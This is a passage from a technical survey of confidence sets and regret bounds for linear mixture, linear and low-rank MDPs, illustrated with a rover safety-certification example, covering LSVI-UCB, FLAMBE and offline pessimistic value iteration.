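The improved rate does not give a smaller set for modest amounts of data. With d = 10, a thousand observations, feature vectors of length at most 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the R term alone adds about 73R to the radius with the improved rate, while the whole noise part of the 2011 radius is about 7R.

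### Where a value-targeted set is wide

A safety bound computed from a value-targeted set is valid, but how tight it is depends on whether the value functions used in training distinguished the outcomes that matter for safety.

Suppose the rover attempts 1,000 legs from the same place. Each leg ends with the rover arriving, turning back or falling into a crater, and each of the three base kernels produces a different one of these outcomes with certainty. The only reward is 1 for arriving, so V is 1 for arriving and 0 for the other two outcomes, and φ_V = (1, 0, 0) on every leg. With λ = 1, the Gram matrix is diagonal with entries 1,001, 1 and 1, and with δ = 0.05 the radius is about 2.80.

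If the rover arrived 900 times and turned back 100 times, the interval for the arrival probability is about 0.81 to 0.99. The ellipsoid alone allows a "probability" of falling of up to 2.8. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 reduces this to 0.19, which is what remains when the arrival probability is 0.81. The lower bound on the probability of surviving twenty legs is then 0.81²⁰, or about 0.015. But the rover never fell in those 1,000 legs, and an exact binomial bound at the same δ puts the probability of falling below 0.003, which would give a survival probability of at least 0.94. The regression did not use this information because a fall and a retreat have the same value.

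Ayoub and colleagues designed an experiment, WideTree, that has the same structure. The agent first moves to one of two intermediate states and then to one of many end states, and the reward depends only on the first move. UCRL-VTR soon had low regret, although its transition model was as poor as that of a variant with random exploration. The algorithm that fitted next-state frequencies learned the task more slowly because it kept exploring the second layer of transitions. In their other test environment, a chain of three to five states, UCRL-VTR did learn an accurate model, but they call this an accident of the environment.

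The problem also arises in practice. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games at a very high level, also trains its model on predicted values, as Ayoub and colleagues point out. A safety property of a system trained this way may depend on distinctions that its training never rewarded it for making.

A designer who knows which event matters can use it as a regression target. In the rover example, regressing on "fell or did not fall" gives an ellipsoid that is narrow in the third direction. Splitting δ between the two regressions and intersecting the two sets lowers the bound on falling from 0.19 to 0.09. The bound is still far above 0.003, partly because this radius does not account for the low variance of rare events.

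Ayoub and colleagues tested intersections of this kind that combine value targets with next-state targets, and these performed about the same as value targets alone. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) intersects an ellipsoid built from new data with one built from both new data and older logs. Optimising over the intersection at a given state-action pair remains tractable.

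However, the target must be fixed before the outcomes it is applied to are observed. The event "fell" meets this condition, but the probability of surviving the next ten steps does not if it is computed from a model fitted to the same log, because it then depends on those outcomes. A designer would have to compute that probability from separate data or prove a bound that holds for all such functions at once.

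### Regression on next states

Transition-targeted regression uses the next state as its target, written as a vector with a 1 for the state that occurred and a 0 for every other possible successor. It fits the predicted probabilities φ(s′ | s, a)·θ to this vector, where φ(s′ | s, a) = (P₁(s′ | s, a), …, P_d(s′ | s, a)). The Gram matrix sums φφᵀ over all possible successors of each visited state-action pair.

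The resulting set bounds the error in the probability of every event at the visited pairs. Let Δ be the error in the weights. The L1 error of the kernel at a pair (s, a) is Σ|φ(s′ | s, a)·Δ|, summed over the successors s′. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most √U times the square root of Σ(φ(s′ | s, a)·Δ)², where U is the number of successors. The Gram matrix accumulates this sum of squares. The factor √U corresponds to the √S in the counting case.

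Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this regression to learn, from a fixed dataset, policies that still work if the weights shift after training. When the targets are values, they report a data-coverage problem that is hard to bypass in their analysis. The cause is presumably the one in the rover example. Their guarantee involves the value functions of worst-case models, and the data may not be informative about those. So far, this is a difficulty with the proof. In their simulations, on a problem with five states and three steps, policies learned with either kind of regression held up better than non-robust ones under large shifts.

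With next-state targets, the errors for the successors of one state-action pair add up to zero, so they are not independent. Liu and Xu explain that the 2011 bound therefore does not apply, and they use one by Li, Zhao and Zhou instead. They also assume that every possible transition has a probability above some p_min, which limits each pair to at most about 1/p_min successors.

The constants in their radius are large. For the thousand legs, with λ = 3 as they recommend and p_min just below 0.1, the radius is about 38, and the interval around each weight has a half-width of 1.2. Reducing the half-width to 0.05 would take about 1.6 million legs. Counting outcomes, with the radius from the first section, gives a total variation error of 0.05 from the thousand legs already in the log. The regression is useful only when the data are spread over too many positions for counting at each one to work.

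Schnitzer and colleagues first compute an ordinary confidence interval for each distinct transition probability, pooling the observations of all transitions that share the same formula. They then keep only the parameters that are consistent with every interval. This method uses neither the value targets nor the new inequality.

None of these methods can distinguish base kernels that agree wherever the data were collected. If the wet-ground and ice simulators differ only on slopes, and the vehicle has driven only on flat ground, neither next-state targets nor value targets give any information about the simulators' relative weights.

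### Keeping the probabilities valid

The bound of 0.19 on the risk of falling depended on discarding weight vectors that do not describe a probability distribution. With those vectors included, the bound would still have been valid but too loose to be useful.

Liu and Xu intersect their ellipsoid with the set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, which takes only a few constraints. This is safe if the true kernel is such a mixture. But negative weights can also produce valid kernels. If P₁ gives two outcomes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and P₂ gives them (0.4, 0.6), the weights (1.5, −0.5) yield (0.55, 0.45). Ruling out negative weights without a reason could therefore exclude the true system. The alternative is to require P_θ(s′ | s, a) ≥ 0 for every transition, but one constraint per transition is impractical for very large systems. Schnitzer and colleagues define their models so that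 every parameter vector in the allowed box gives valid probabilities.

Intersecting a set with such constraints can produce an empty set. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026), which also uses next-state targets, replaces an empty set at a state-action pair with the set of all next-state distributions. This replacement always contains the true distribution but gives no information about it.

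For some features, no weight vector θ gives valid probabilities at every state-action pair. Suppose there is a single feature (d = 1) and two state-action pairs with two successors each. If the features of the successors are 1 and 1 at the first pair, the probabilities add up to 1 only for θ = ½. If they are 1 and 0 at the second, θ has to be 1. Mixtures of genuine simulators do not have this problem, but features that a designer or a neural network supplies may well have it.

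Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logit Function Approximation*, study a model that Hwang and Oh introduced to avoid it:

P_θ(s′ | s, a) = exp(φ(s′ | s, a)·θ) / Σ exp(φ(s″ | s, a)·θ),

where the sum runs over the states s″ reachable from the pair. Every θ gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. The last layer of many neural networks has the same form. The learner has to know which states are reachable, and it estimates θ by maximum likelihood instead of least squares.

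Regret bounds for this model depend on a number κ, which is at most the smallest product of two successor probabilities that any allowed θ can produce. When κ is small, some probabilities barely change with θ. With U reachable states, feature vectors of length at most 1 and ‖θ‖ at most B, 1/κ lies between U² and (U·exp(2B))². For U = 10 and B = 1, that is between 100 and about 5,500. Hwang and Oh's regret bound is proportional to 1/κ, so it grows with the number of reachable states. Li and colleagues prove a bound of Õ(dH²√K + d²H²/κ), in which κ affects only the term that does not grow with the number of episodes K.

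That term matters for safety because allowing for rare failures makes it very large. Under these limits on φ and θ, every reachable state has probability at least 1/(U·exp(2B)), which is about 0.0135 in the example. A model that allows a one-in-a-million failure therefore needs a larger B, and its 1/κ is at least a million. With d = 10 and H = 20, the second term is then at least 4 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants. Since an episode earns at most 20, the bound is uninformative until about two billion episodes have passed.

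## Linear MDPs and the limits of what they reveal about transitions

A designer who uses a linear mixture model has to supply d complete transition kernels, and often nobody has built such simulators. A linear MDP requires only a feature map for the current state and action. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define it by two conditions at each step h of an episode:

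P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_h.

The designer knows φ but not the vector θ_h or the d measures in μ_h, which may be signed. The normalisation is that ‖φ(s, a)‖ is at most 1, while θ_h and the vector of total masses μ_h(𝒮) have length at most √d. (The positive and negative parts of a signed measure can cancel in its total mass, so the proofs need slightly more: ∫f dμ_h must have length at most √d for every function f with values between 0 and 1.)

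The paper's first example is the tabular system from the first section, in which every state-action pair has its own coordinate. In its second example, the entries of φ(s, a) are non-negative and add up to 1, and each μⁱ is a probability distribution. Suppose a rover's state consists of all its readings at the end of a drive, including images of the ground ahead, and φ(s, a) lists the shares of the next route that cross sand, gravel and rock. Then μ¹ is the distribution of readings after a drive on sand alone, and the model assumes that a mixed route leads to the corresponding mixture of the three distributions. The designer doesn't need to know any of these distributions, which range over an enormous number of possible images.

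The weights in a linear MDP are known and vary with the state and action, whereas those in a linear mixture model are unknown and the same everywhere. A linear MDP can therefore describe a region that is icy in the north and dry in the south, but the current state affects the next one only through the d features.

### Every policy's value is linear in the features

Let f be any function of the next state. Its expected value is

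E[f(s′) | s, a] = ∫ f(s′) φ(s, a)·dμ_h(s′) = φ(s, a)·w_f, where w_f = ∫ f dμ_h.

So the expectation is linear in φ, however complicated f is. Write V^π_h(s) for the expected reward of a policy π from state s at step h onwards, and Q^π_h(s, a) for the same quantity when the first action is a. Taking f = V^π_{h+1} gives

Q^π_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·(θ_h + ∫ V^π_{h+1} dμ_h).

In a linear MDP, the action value of every policy is linear in φ, even if the policy is a neural network. More generally, if a learner computes V_{h+1} for a policy from any linear estimate of Q_{h+1}, the exact Bellman backup of V_{h+1} is also linear in φ. Conversely, Jin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the backup is linear for all policies and all linear estimates only if the transitions are linear in φ.

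The same argument applies to safety. The probability of landing in a set B is φ(s, a)·μ_h(B). The probability that π avoids unsafe states from step h onwards is also linear in φ, because it is the expected value of a function of s′ that equals 0 at unsafe states and, at every other state, the probability that π stays safe from there on.

### LSVI-UCB

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), estimates these weight vectors and never fits a transition kernel. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step, starting with Q_{H+1} = 0. At each step h it does the following:

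1. For every earlier episode, compute a target: the reward received at step h plus max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′), the predicted future reward from the state that came next.
2. Fit the targets by ridge regression on φ, which gives a weight vector w_h and a Gram matrix Λ_h.
3. Set Q_h(s, a) = min{φ·w_h + β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), H}.

During the episode, the algorithm takes the action with the highest Q_h. The bonus, the term with β, is the half-width of the regression's confidence interval. The quantity 1/(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) is effectively the number of past observations in the direction φ. If β is large enough, induction from the last step shows that Q_h is at least the best achievable future reward at every state and action.

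The algorithm evaluates Q only at states that have occurred, so its running time and memory do not depend on the number of states. He, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* that value-targeted regression has to average the value function over each base kernel, which can take a lot of computation or even be intractable.

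### Why the regression needs a covering argument

In a linear mixture model, all value functions share one unknown vector θ, so old regression targets remain usable after the value function changes. In a linear MDP, the unknown vector w_V = ∫V dμ_h depends on V, so the learner has to recompute all the old targets whenever it updates V. But it derived the new V from data that include the next states s′ at which it now evaluates V. The confidence ellipsoid requires the noise V(s′) − E[V(s′)] to have mean zero given the past, and this can fail when V depends on s′.

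The regression can be badly wrong when V depends on the logged data. For an extreme example, suppose the next state has a continuous distribution, and V equals 1 at the next states in the log and 0 everywhere else. Every target is 1, so the regression predicts a value near 1, although the true expected value is 0.

LSVI-UCB cannot produce such a V. Its value functions all have the form

V(s) = min{max over a of [φ(s, a)·w + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s, a))], H},

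which depends only on the d entries of w and the d² entries of Λ⁻¹. Jin and colleagues choose a finite set of functions, called a covering, such that every V of this form is within a small distance ε of some member. They apply the ellipsoid bound to each member, divide δ among them, and add an allowance for ε. If the covering has N members, ln(1/δ) in the squared radius becomes ln(N/δ). Since ln N is of order d², β grows from order H√d to order dH.

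The covering terms make the confidence intervals much wider. With d = 10, H = 20, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a thousand episodes, Jin and colleagues' explicit bound on the noise term is about 2,000. Without the covering terms it would be about 250. For a feature vector of length 1, the half-width is at least the radius divided by √1,001, so it is at least 63 with the covering terms and 8 without them. Values lie between 0 and 20, so after a thousand episodes the intervals with the covering terms give no information.

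### The regret and its improvement

The regret analysis is similar to the one for linear mixtures. Over K episodes, the widths √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) add up to at most about H√(dK). Multiplying by β gives a regret of order d^{3/2}H²√K, which Jin and colleagues write as Õ(√(d³H³T)) with T = KH. Their algorithm was the first for linear MDPs to achieve polynomial running time and sample complexity without a simulator or further assumptions.

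For d = 10 and H = 20, the average shortfall drops to 1 after about 160 million episodes, compared with 800,000 for linear mixtures, ignoring constants and logarithms.

He and colleagues close this gap with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++, whose regret is Õ(d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸). For large K this matches the lower bound of Zhou and colleagues. The improvement in d comes from splitting the estimated value function into the optimal value function V* and the difference between the two. V* does not depend on the data, so the regression needs no covering for it. The difference still needs covering, but it shrinks as learning proceeds, so the extra error from covering it eventually becomes negligible.

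Like the improved algorithm for linear mixtures, LSVI-UCB++ weights each observation by an estimate of its variance. A weight chosen in one episode has to remain valid later, so the algorithm keeps its value estimates from rising by taking the minimum of the new estimate and all earlier ones. A minimum of K functions would need a much larger covering, so the algorithm updates its estimates only when the determinant of some Gram matrix has doubled, which happens at most about dH ln K times. He and colleagues found an error in how an earlier paper by Hu and colleagues, which claimed the same rate, handled the dependence between V and the data. Hu and colleagues later repaired it using the rule of rare updates.

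At d = 10 and H = 20, the second term of the new bound is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, so the bound becomes smaller than the original one only after about 5 × 10²⁶ episodes, again ignoring constants. The result settles the best rate in theory, but it gives no better guarantee for realistic amounts of data.

### No finite sample identifies the kernel

None of these regressions estimates μ_h itself, which has infinitely many degrees of freedom when there are infinitely many states. Jin and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can establish from finitely many samples that its estimated kernel is close to the true one in total variation.

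The simplest linear MDP shows why. It has a single feature that always equals 1, so every next state comes from the same unknown distribution μ. Let the next state be a number between 0 and 1, and divide this interval into 10¹⁴ equal cells. Compare the uniform distribution with one that is uniform on a randomly chosen half of the cells. The total variation distance between them is ½. In a million samples, the chance that any two fall in the same cell is at most about 1% under either distribution. If no two do, the samples occupy a million different cells, and every set of a million cells is equally likely in both cases. The two distributions therefore cannot be told apart from the data, and a reliable confidence set will usually have to contain distributions that are ½ apart. By contrast, 740 samples are enough to estimate the probability of one fixed set to within 0.05, as the first section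 showed.

If the number of states S is finite, the transitions can be learned in total variation, but the number of samples needed still grows with S because the features don't reduce the number of possible successor states. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, note that total variation bounds scale with √S. Dividing δ among all 2^S events, with data spread evenly over the feature directions, gives an error of roughly √(dS ln 2 / (2n)) after n samples. With S = 10⁶ and d = 10, reaching an error of 0.05 takes about 1.4 × 10⁹ samples. That is a million times fewer than the 1.4 × 10¹⁵ that counting needed, because the features pool ten million state-action pairs into ten directions.

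LSVI-UCB avoids this cost because it only needs accurate expectations for value functions of one particular form.

### Certifying one policy by backward recursion

Accurate expectations are enough to bound the probability that a given policy stays safe. Fix a policy π and a set of safe states. Let L_{H+1}(s) be 1 if s is safe and 0 otherwise. Then, for h = H, …, 1, regress the recorded values L_{h+1}(s′) on φ to obtain ŵ_h, and set

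L_h(s) = max{0, φ(s, π(s))·ŵ_h − β√(φ(s, π(s))ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s, π(s)))} if s is safe, and 0 otherwise.

L₁(s₁) is a lower bound on the probability that π keeps the system safe for H steps from a safe state s₁. To prove this, suppose L_{h+1} is at most the true safety probability from step h + 1 onwards in every state. Then the regression estimate minus the bonus is at most the true expectation of L_{h+1}(s′), which is at most the true safety probability from step h. Jin and colleagues use the same argument with the inequalities reversed to show that LSVI-UCB is optimistic, and He and colleagues subtract a bonus in the same way to bound the optimal value from below.

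The radius β must be valid for the data-dependent function L_{h+1}. A covering argument can ensure this. Another way is to use separate episodes for each step, so that L_{h+1} is fixed before the data for step h are used and the ellipsoid bound for a single fixed function applies. If the data collection adapts to earlier results, this requires collecting the episodes for the last step first. In the earlier example, covering multiplied the squared radius, and hence the required data, by about 66. Splitting the data among 20 steps requires less data.

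Suppose the rover has made 1,000 drives on each of sand, gravel and rock for each of twenty steps, 60,000 drives in all. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05 split across the steps, β is about 4.6 and the half-width on any one terrain is about 0.145. Even if no drive ever ended in an unsafe state, the bound would lose 0.145 per step and reach zero after seven steps. Limiting the loss to 0.1 over all twenty steps would take about 1.2 million drives per terrain and step. The variance-based inequalities described earlier could reduce this number considerably, since targets that rarely vary have little noise.

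The soundness argument in the first section holds for all policies at once, but this recursion does not, because β is valid only for functions fixed in advance or included in the covering. If an engineer trains a neural-network policy on a log and then certifies it on the same log, L_{h+1} depends on the recorded next states through the policy, and the guarantee no longer holds. Certifying the policy on fresh data would solve the problem, as would using a policy that always takes the action with the highest lower bound. The functions for such a policy have nearly the same form as those of LSVI-UCB, so a covering of similar size is enough.

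### Properties chosen after the data

Reward-free exploration is for cases where the designer does not yet know which property will matter. The learner first explores without a reward. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the learner has to find a good policy for it without collecting more data. Wang and colleagues (2020) and Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for linear MDPs with known features.

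A learner can collect a single log that gives narrow intervals for many different rewards or safety properties, because the width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) depends on which feature vectors the learner has visited and not on the reward. The learner can use the width itself as a reward, which makes it explore directions with little data until the widths are small wherever its policies can go. The width stays large in directions that no policy can reach, but the system never goes there.

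The radius must still account for the property being chosen after the data are collected. For a list of M candidate properties, the designer divides δ by M, so a million candidates add only about 14 to ln(1/δ). A covering argument handles a family of properties described by a few parameters, but neither method works for arbitrary sets of states. For example, suppose an auditor looks at the log and declares unsafe every state that does not appear in it. The regression estimate of the probability of reaching an unsafe state is then 0, but the true probability is 1 if next states have a continuous distribution.

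### The models behind the bonus

LSVI-UCB keeps no set of models, but Neu and Pike-Burke prove that it is equivalent to an algorithm that does. Searching a suitable set for the most favourable model gives the same result as working backwards with a bonus equal to the largest amount by which any model in the set can raise the expected value of the next state.

The set has its centre at the kernel that the regression implies,

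P̂(· | s, a) = Σᵢ φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ · (a unit mass at s′ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. The weights in this sum can be negative. Suppose the rover has driven only on pure sand and on routes that are half sand and half gravel. The estimate for pure gravel is then about twice the estimate for the mixed route minus the one for sand. If a fault occurred on 10% of the sand drives and 4% of the mixed ones, the estimated fault probability on gravel is −2%.

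Neu and Pike-Burke measure the distance between a candidate kernel P̃ and P̂ only through value functions:

D(P̃, P̂) = sup over g in 𝒱 of Σ (P̃(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)) g(s′),

where 𝒱 contains the value functions that the algorithm can produce. The set consists of all kernels for which this distance is at most C√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) at every state-action pair, with C of order dH. With probability at least 1 − δ it contains the true kernel in every episode. Its members are genuine probability distributions, so the soundness argument applies to it. But it may include kernels that are almost as far apart in total variation as possible, provided that they nearly agree on 𝒱. For a safety property whose value functions lie outside 𝒱, the worst case over the set is valid and usually uninformative.

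They also define a set directly on the measures by limiting the error in ∫g dμ for all g in 𝒱 at once. The set is drawn from all real d × S matrices, so it includes signed models, in which "probabilities" can be negative or fail to add up to 1. Using it reduces the regret by a factor of √d, but the learner has to maximise a convex function over a convex set, which is intractable in general. The minimum value of a policy over signed models is still a valid lower bound if they include the true kernel, but it can be negative. Computing it step by step is also no longer justified, because if a model gives a state a weight of −0.1, raising that state's future value lowers the predicted value of the present state. The backward recursion for L_h avoids this problem because its proof averages only under the true kernel.

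If the features are non-negative shares and the measures are known to be probability distributions, as in the terrain example, the designer can restore a set of valid kernels by requiring every candidate's measures to be probability distributions. This does not make the set small in total variation, which requires the measures to have a finite description. Yang and Wang's model from the previous section provides one, because it amounts to assuming that μ(s′) = Mψ(s′) with only the matrix M unknown. Jin and colleagues identify this as the main difference from their setting. Under this assumption the model is also a linear mixture, and an ellipsoid around the entries of M bounds the error of the whole kernel.

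Linear mixture MDPs and linear MDPs have the same optimal regret rate, up to logarithmic factors, but the designer learns different things about the transitions in each.

| | Linear mixture model | Linear MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Known | d base kernels | The feature map φ |
| Unknown | d weights θ | d measures μ over next states, with no limit on their degrees of freedom |
| Mixing weights | The same at every state and action | Vary with the state and action |
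| Regression target | Each recorded value keeps the value function of its own episode | The learner recomputes all targets whenever the value function changes |
| Covering argument | Not needed | Needed for data-dependent value functions |
| Work per update | Averages of the value function under each base kernel | The value function at recorded next states only |
| Best regret rate, if transitions differ between steps | Õ(d√(H³K)) | Õ(d√(H³K)), once K is very large |
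| What the data can pin down | The whole kernel, if the data separate the base kernels | Expectations of functions in a limited class |
| Safety property chosen after seeing the data | Any, if the set of weights is small | Only one from a list or family that the radius allows for |

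## Low-rank models, offline data and coverage

A linear MDP requires the designer to write down the feature map φ in advance. For a rover that perceives the ground through cameras, engineers would more likely train a neural network to produce the features, so φ is unknown too. The low-rank MDP describes this situation. Its kernel has the same form as that of a linear MDP,

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ_h(s, a)·μ_h(s′),

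with the same normalisation, but the designer knows neither the d features nor the d measures. A table of this kernel, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, has rank at most d, hence the name.

Instead of φ, the designer supplies a class Φ of candidate feature maps and a class Ψ of candidate measures. Realizability now means that Φ contains the true φ_h and Ψ contains the true μ_h at every step.

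### Why low rank is not enough

Without such classes, low rank is of little help, as *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves with a simple example. The system has S states and two actions. In each state, one action leads to a good end state and the other to a bad one, and the good action varies from state to state without any pattern. The kernel has rank 2, because the feature vector only has to record whether the action is the good one. An algorithm given this feature map would learn the system from a couple of episodes. Without the map, an observation in one state gives no information about any other. For every algorithm that collects at most S/2 episodes, there is a system of this kind on which the recommended policy is worse than the best one by at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/8.

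A class Φ that covers all systems of this kind needs 2^S maps. The sample sizes below grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so for this class they would again be proportional to S.

The terrain example from the previous section is a latent-variable model. In such a model, φ gives the probabilities of a hidden value, here the terrain, which then determines the distribution of the next state. Every latent-variable model with d latent values is a low-rank MDP of dimension d. However, Agarwal and colleagues show that some low-rank MDPs with on the order of k² features need a number of latent values exponential in k, because the features and measures of a low-rank MDP may be negative. A designer who requires φ to be a vector of probabilities, to guarantee valid next-state distributions, may therefore exclude the true system unless the number of latent values is very large.

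### Maximum likelihood and its average guarantee

The usual way to fit a low-rank model is maximum likelihood. The learner picks the pair (φ̂, μ̂) that maximises Σ ln(φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)·μ(s′ᵢ)), the log-probability of the recorded next states. Every pair in the two classes has to give genuine probability distributions. If P̂ is the fitted kernel and P* the true one, then with probability at least 1 − δ

(1/n) Σ E[TV(P̂, P*)²] ≤ 2 ln(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / n,

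where the i-th expectation is over the distribution that the i-th state-action pair came from. The result is classical for independent data. Agarwal and colleagues adapt it to data in which later pairs depend on earlier outcomes.

For finite classes the proof is short and resembles the one for the confidence ellipsoid. For a fixed candidate P, each observation contributes a factor √(P(s′ | s, a)/P*(s′ | s, a)), divided by its expected value given the past. The running product of these factors is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, so it reaches |Φ||Ψ|/δ with probability at most δ/(|Φ||Ψ|). By a union bound, the products for all candidates stay below that level with probability at least 1 − δ. For the maximum-likelihood candidate, the product of the square roots alone is at least 1, because its likelihood is at least that of P*, which is also a candidate. The product of the expected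 values is therefore at least δ/(|Φ||Ψ|). Each expected value is at most exp(−½E[TV(P, P*)²]), so taking logarithms gives the bound.

With a million candidates in each class and δ = 0.05, ln(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) is about 30.6, and reaching an average squared error of 10⁻⁴ requires about 610,000 observations. But a neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 settings, and counting each one as a candidate would raise the requirement to about 4 × 10¹¹ observations. More refined measures of a class's size can give lower requirements.

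This guarantee is weak for safety because it bounds only the average error. A model can have an average squared error of 10⁻⁴ while being exact on 99.99% of the data and completely wrong, at total variation distance 1, on the other 0.01%. If that 0.01% consists of drives across loose scree, the model may always predict a safe crossing when the rover in fact always falls.

A single recorded fall rules out a model that gives falls probability zero, and 610,000 drives would include about 61 on scree. Using this fact improves the bound by only a factor of two. A region that holds 0.005% of the data receives about 31 of the drives on average, and the chance that it receives none is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If there are 10¹² candidates, each wrong on its own region of this size, and the regions barely overlap, then some region stays empty with probability close to 5%. The log then contains no evidence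 against the candidate that is wrong there.

If the deployed policy visits the same regions as the data, it matters less that the model's error is small only on average. Suppose the policy visits no region more than C times as often as the data do. The model's average squared error under the policy is then at most C × 10⁻⁴, so its average error is at most 0.01√C per step. By the simulation lemma, the estimate of the policy's value over twenty steps is off by at most 0.2√C. For C = 25 the bound is 1, which gives no information.

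### FLAMBE

A learner that can still interact with the system can reduce C by going where its data are thin. But it needs features to recognise thin data, and it needs varied data to learn the features. FLAMBE, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, alternates between the two. Starting from uniformly random actions, it repeats these steps:

1. For each step h, follow the current exploratory policy up to step h, take a random action, and record the next state. Add the transition to all earlier ones.
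2. Refit φ̂_h and μ̂_h by maximum likelihood on all transitions so far.
3. Plan inside the fitted model. Start with Λ equal to the identity matrix, find the policy with the largest expected φ̂ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̂, add that policy's average φ̂φ̂ᵀ to Λ, and repeat until no policy scores above a threshold.
4. Use a random mixture of the policies found, followed by random actions, as the next exploratory policy.

Step 3 ends because the bound on the sum of squared widths from the section on ellipsoids limits how often a policy can find an unfamiliar direction.

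The reason for exploring in feature space is that a state is the result of the previous step. Let e(s) be the model's error in state s at step h. Under any policy, the expected value of e at step h is

E[φ_{h−1}(s, a)]·∫ e dμ_{h−1},

so the policy affects it only through its average feature vector one step earlier. If the exploratory data cover the directions of φ_{h−1} that a policy can reach, a small error on the data implies a small error for that policy.

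FLAMBE has no access to the true φ, and the fitted features need not resemble it even when the fitted kernel is exact, because multiplying φ by an invertible matrix and μ by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves the kernel unchanged. The algorithm therefore covers the fitted features at step h − 2 and then takes a random action. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting policy either nearly maximises coverage of the true features at step h − 1 or finds new directions at some earlier step, which can happen only a limited number of times.

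With probability at least 1 − δ, FLAMBE's final model satisfies E[TV(P̂_h, P_h)] ≤ ε at every step and for every policy. A verifier can compute a policy's probability of staying safe in the model and subtract Hε to get a lower bound on the true probability. The bound holds for all policies and safety properties at once, including those chosen after seeing the data. A general linear MDP allows no such guarantee because μ can be any distribution, whereas FLAMBE only has to find the right μ among |Ψ| candidates.

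The number of episodes in the guarantee is of order

H²² A⁹ d⁷ ln(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / ε¹⁰,

up to further logarithms, where A is the number of actions. For d = 10, H = 20, ten actions and the classes above, subtracting no more than 0.1 from the safety probability requires ε = 0.005 and about 10⁶⁹ episodes. If the model has the latent-variable form and every candidate in Φ gives probabilities over the latent values, a variant of FLAMBE needs of order H¹¹A⁵d⁵ ln(|Φ||Ψ|/δ)/ε³, with d now the number of latent values. That is about 5 × 10³² in the same example.

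These exponents come from the analysis of an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, and they may not reflect the true difficulty of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues list two older algorithms, OLIVE and one by Sun and colleagues, that find a near-optimal policy in on the order of d²H³A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both enumerate the candidate class, which is infeasible when the class is large, and they guarantee a good policy for only one reward function. Agarwal and colleagues also suspect that the dependence on the number of actions is unavoidable without further assumptions on Φ.

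### Bounding every transition of a finite system

When the number of states S is finite and moderate, the learner does not need candidate classes. Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere (2023), in *Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an S × S transition matrix of rank r for each action. They count how often each transition occurred, replace the table of frequencies with the closest table of rank r using a singular value decomposition, set negative entries to zero and rescale each row to sum to 1. Truncating to rank r reduces the noise in the counts, because the noise spreads over all S directions of the table and only r of them are kept.

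Their bounds hold for every row and every entry, not only on average. In the favourable case, after n transitions, the L1 error of every row is at most of order √(S/n) and the error of every entry is at most of order 1/√(Sn), up to logarithms. For S = 10⁶ and n = 10⁸, ignoring constants, the row error is 0.1 and the error in each transition probability is 10⁻⁷. Simple counting, with only 100 visits per state, would give an L1 radius above 100, which is vacuous because two distributions are at most 2 apart. Ten actions would take about 10⁹ transitions in total, roughly as many as a linear MDP with ten known features needed for the same accuracy. The row-wise rate is the best possible up to logarithms.

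The proof has to handle dependent data, because each transition in the trajectory starts where the last one ended. Stojanovic and colleagues keep only transitions far enough apart in time to be nearly independent, and show that the counts of these transitions behave almost like independent Poisson variables. They then compare the singular vectors with those of a table with one row and column deleted, because the latter do not depend on the noise in the deleted row.

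The favourable case requires the strong assumptions that r is small and known, the singular values are of similar size, no state dominates the singular vectors, and all transitions occur about equally often in the long run. The last condition means that every state can lead to every other in a single step with probability of order 1/S, which is false for anything that moves through space. The paper's exploration scheme also collects one trajectory per action, repeating that action throughout, so a rover would drive north for a whole trajectory and would not visit all states equally often.

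A more general theorem in the paper drops the requirement of equal frequencies, but its row-wise bound is inversely proportional to the share of time the chain spends in its least-visited state. If that share falls by a factor of 100 and nothing else changes, keeping the bound the same size takes 10,000 times as many transitions. The bound also depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value and on the time the chain takes to forget its starting point. All of these are properties of the unknown matrix, and the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so a designer can turn it into a confidence set only by assuming limits on all of them.

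### Fixed datasets with known features

In many applications the learner cannot collect more data at will, because a trial could injure a patient or wreck a vehicle. It has to work with whatever its existing log covers, and that log often comes from human operators.

Picking the policy with the best estimated value is risky in this setting, even with a single decision. Suppose the log contains one trial on each of 100 equally good routes, with noise of standard deviation 1. On average, the route with the best result will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation, because the choice of policy and the estimation error come from the same data. They avoid it with pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts LSVI-UCB's bonus instead of adding it, and so takes the action with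 the highest lower bound.

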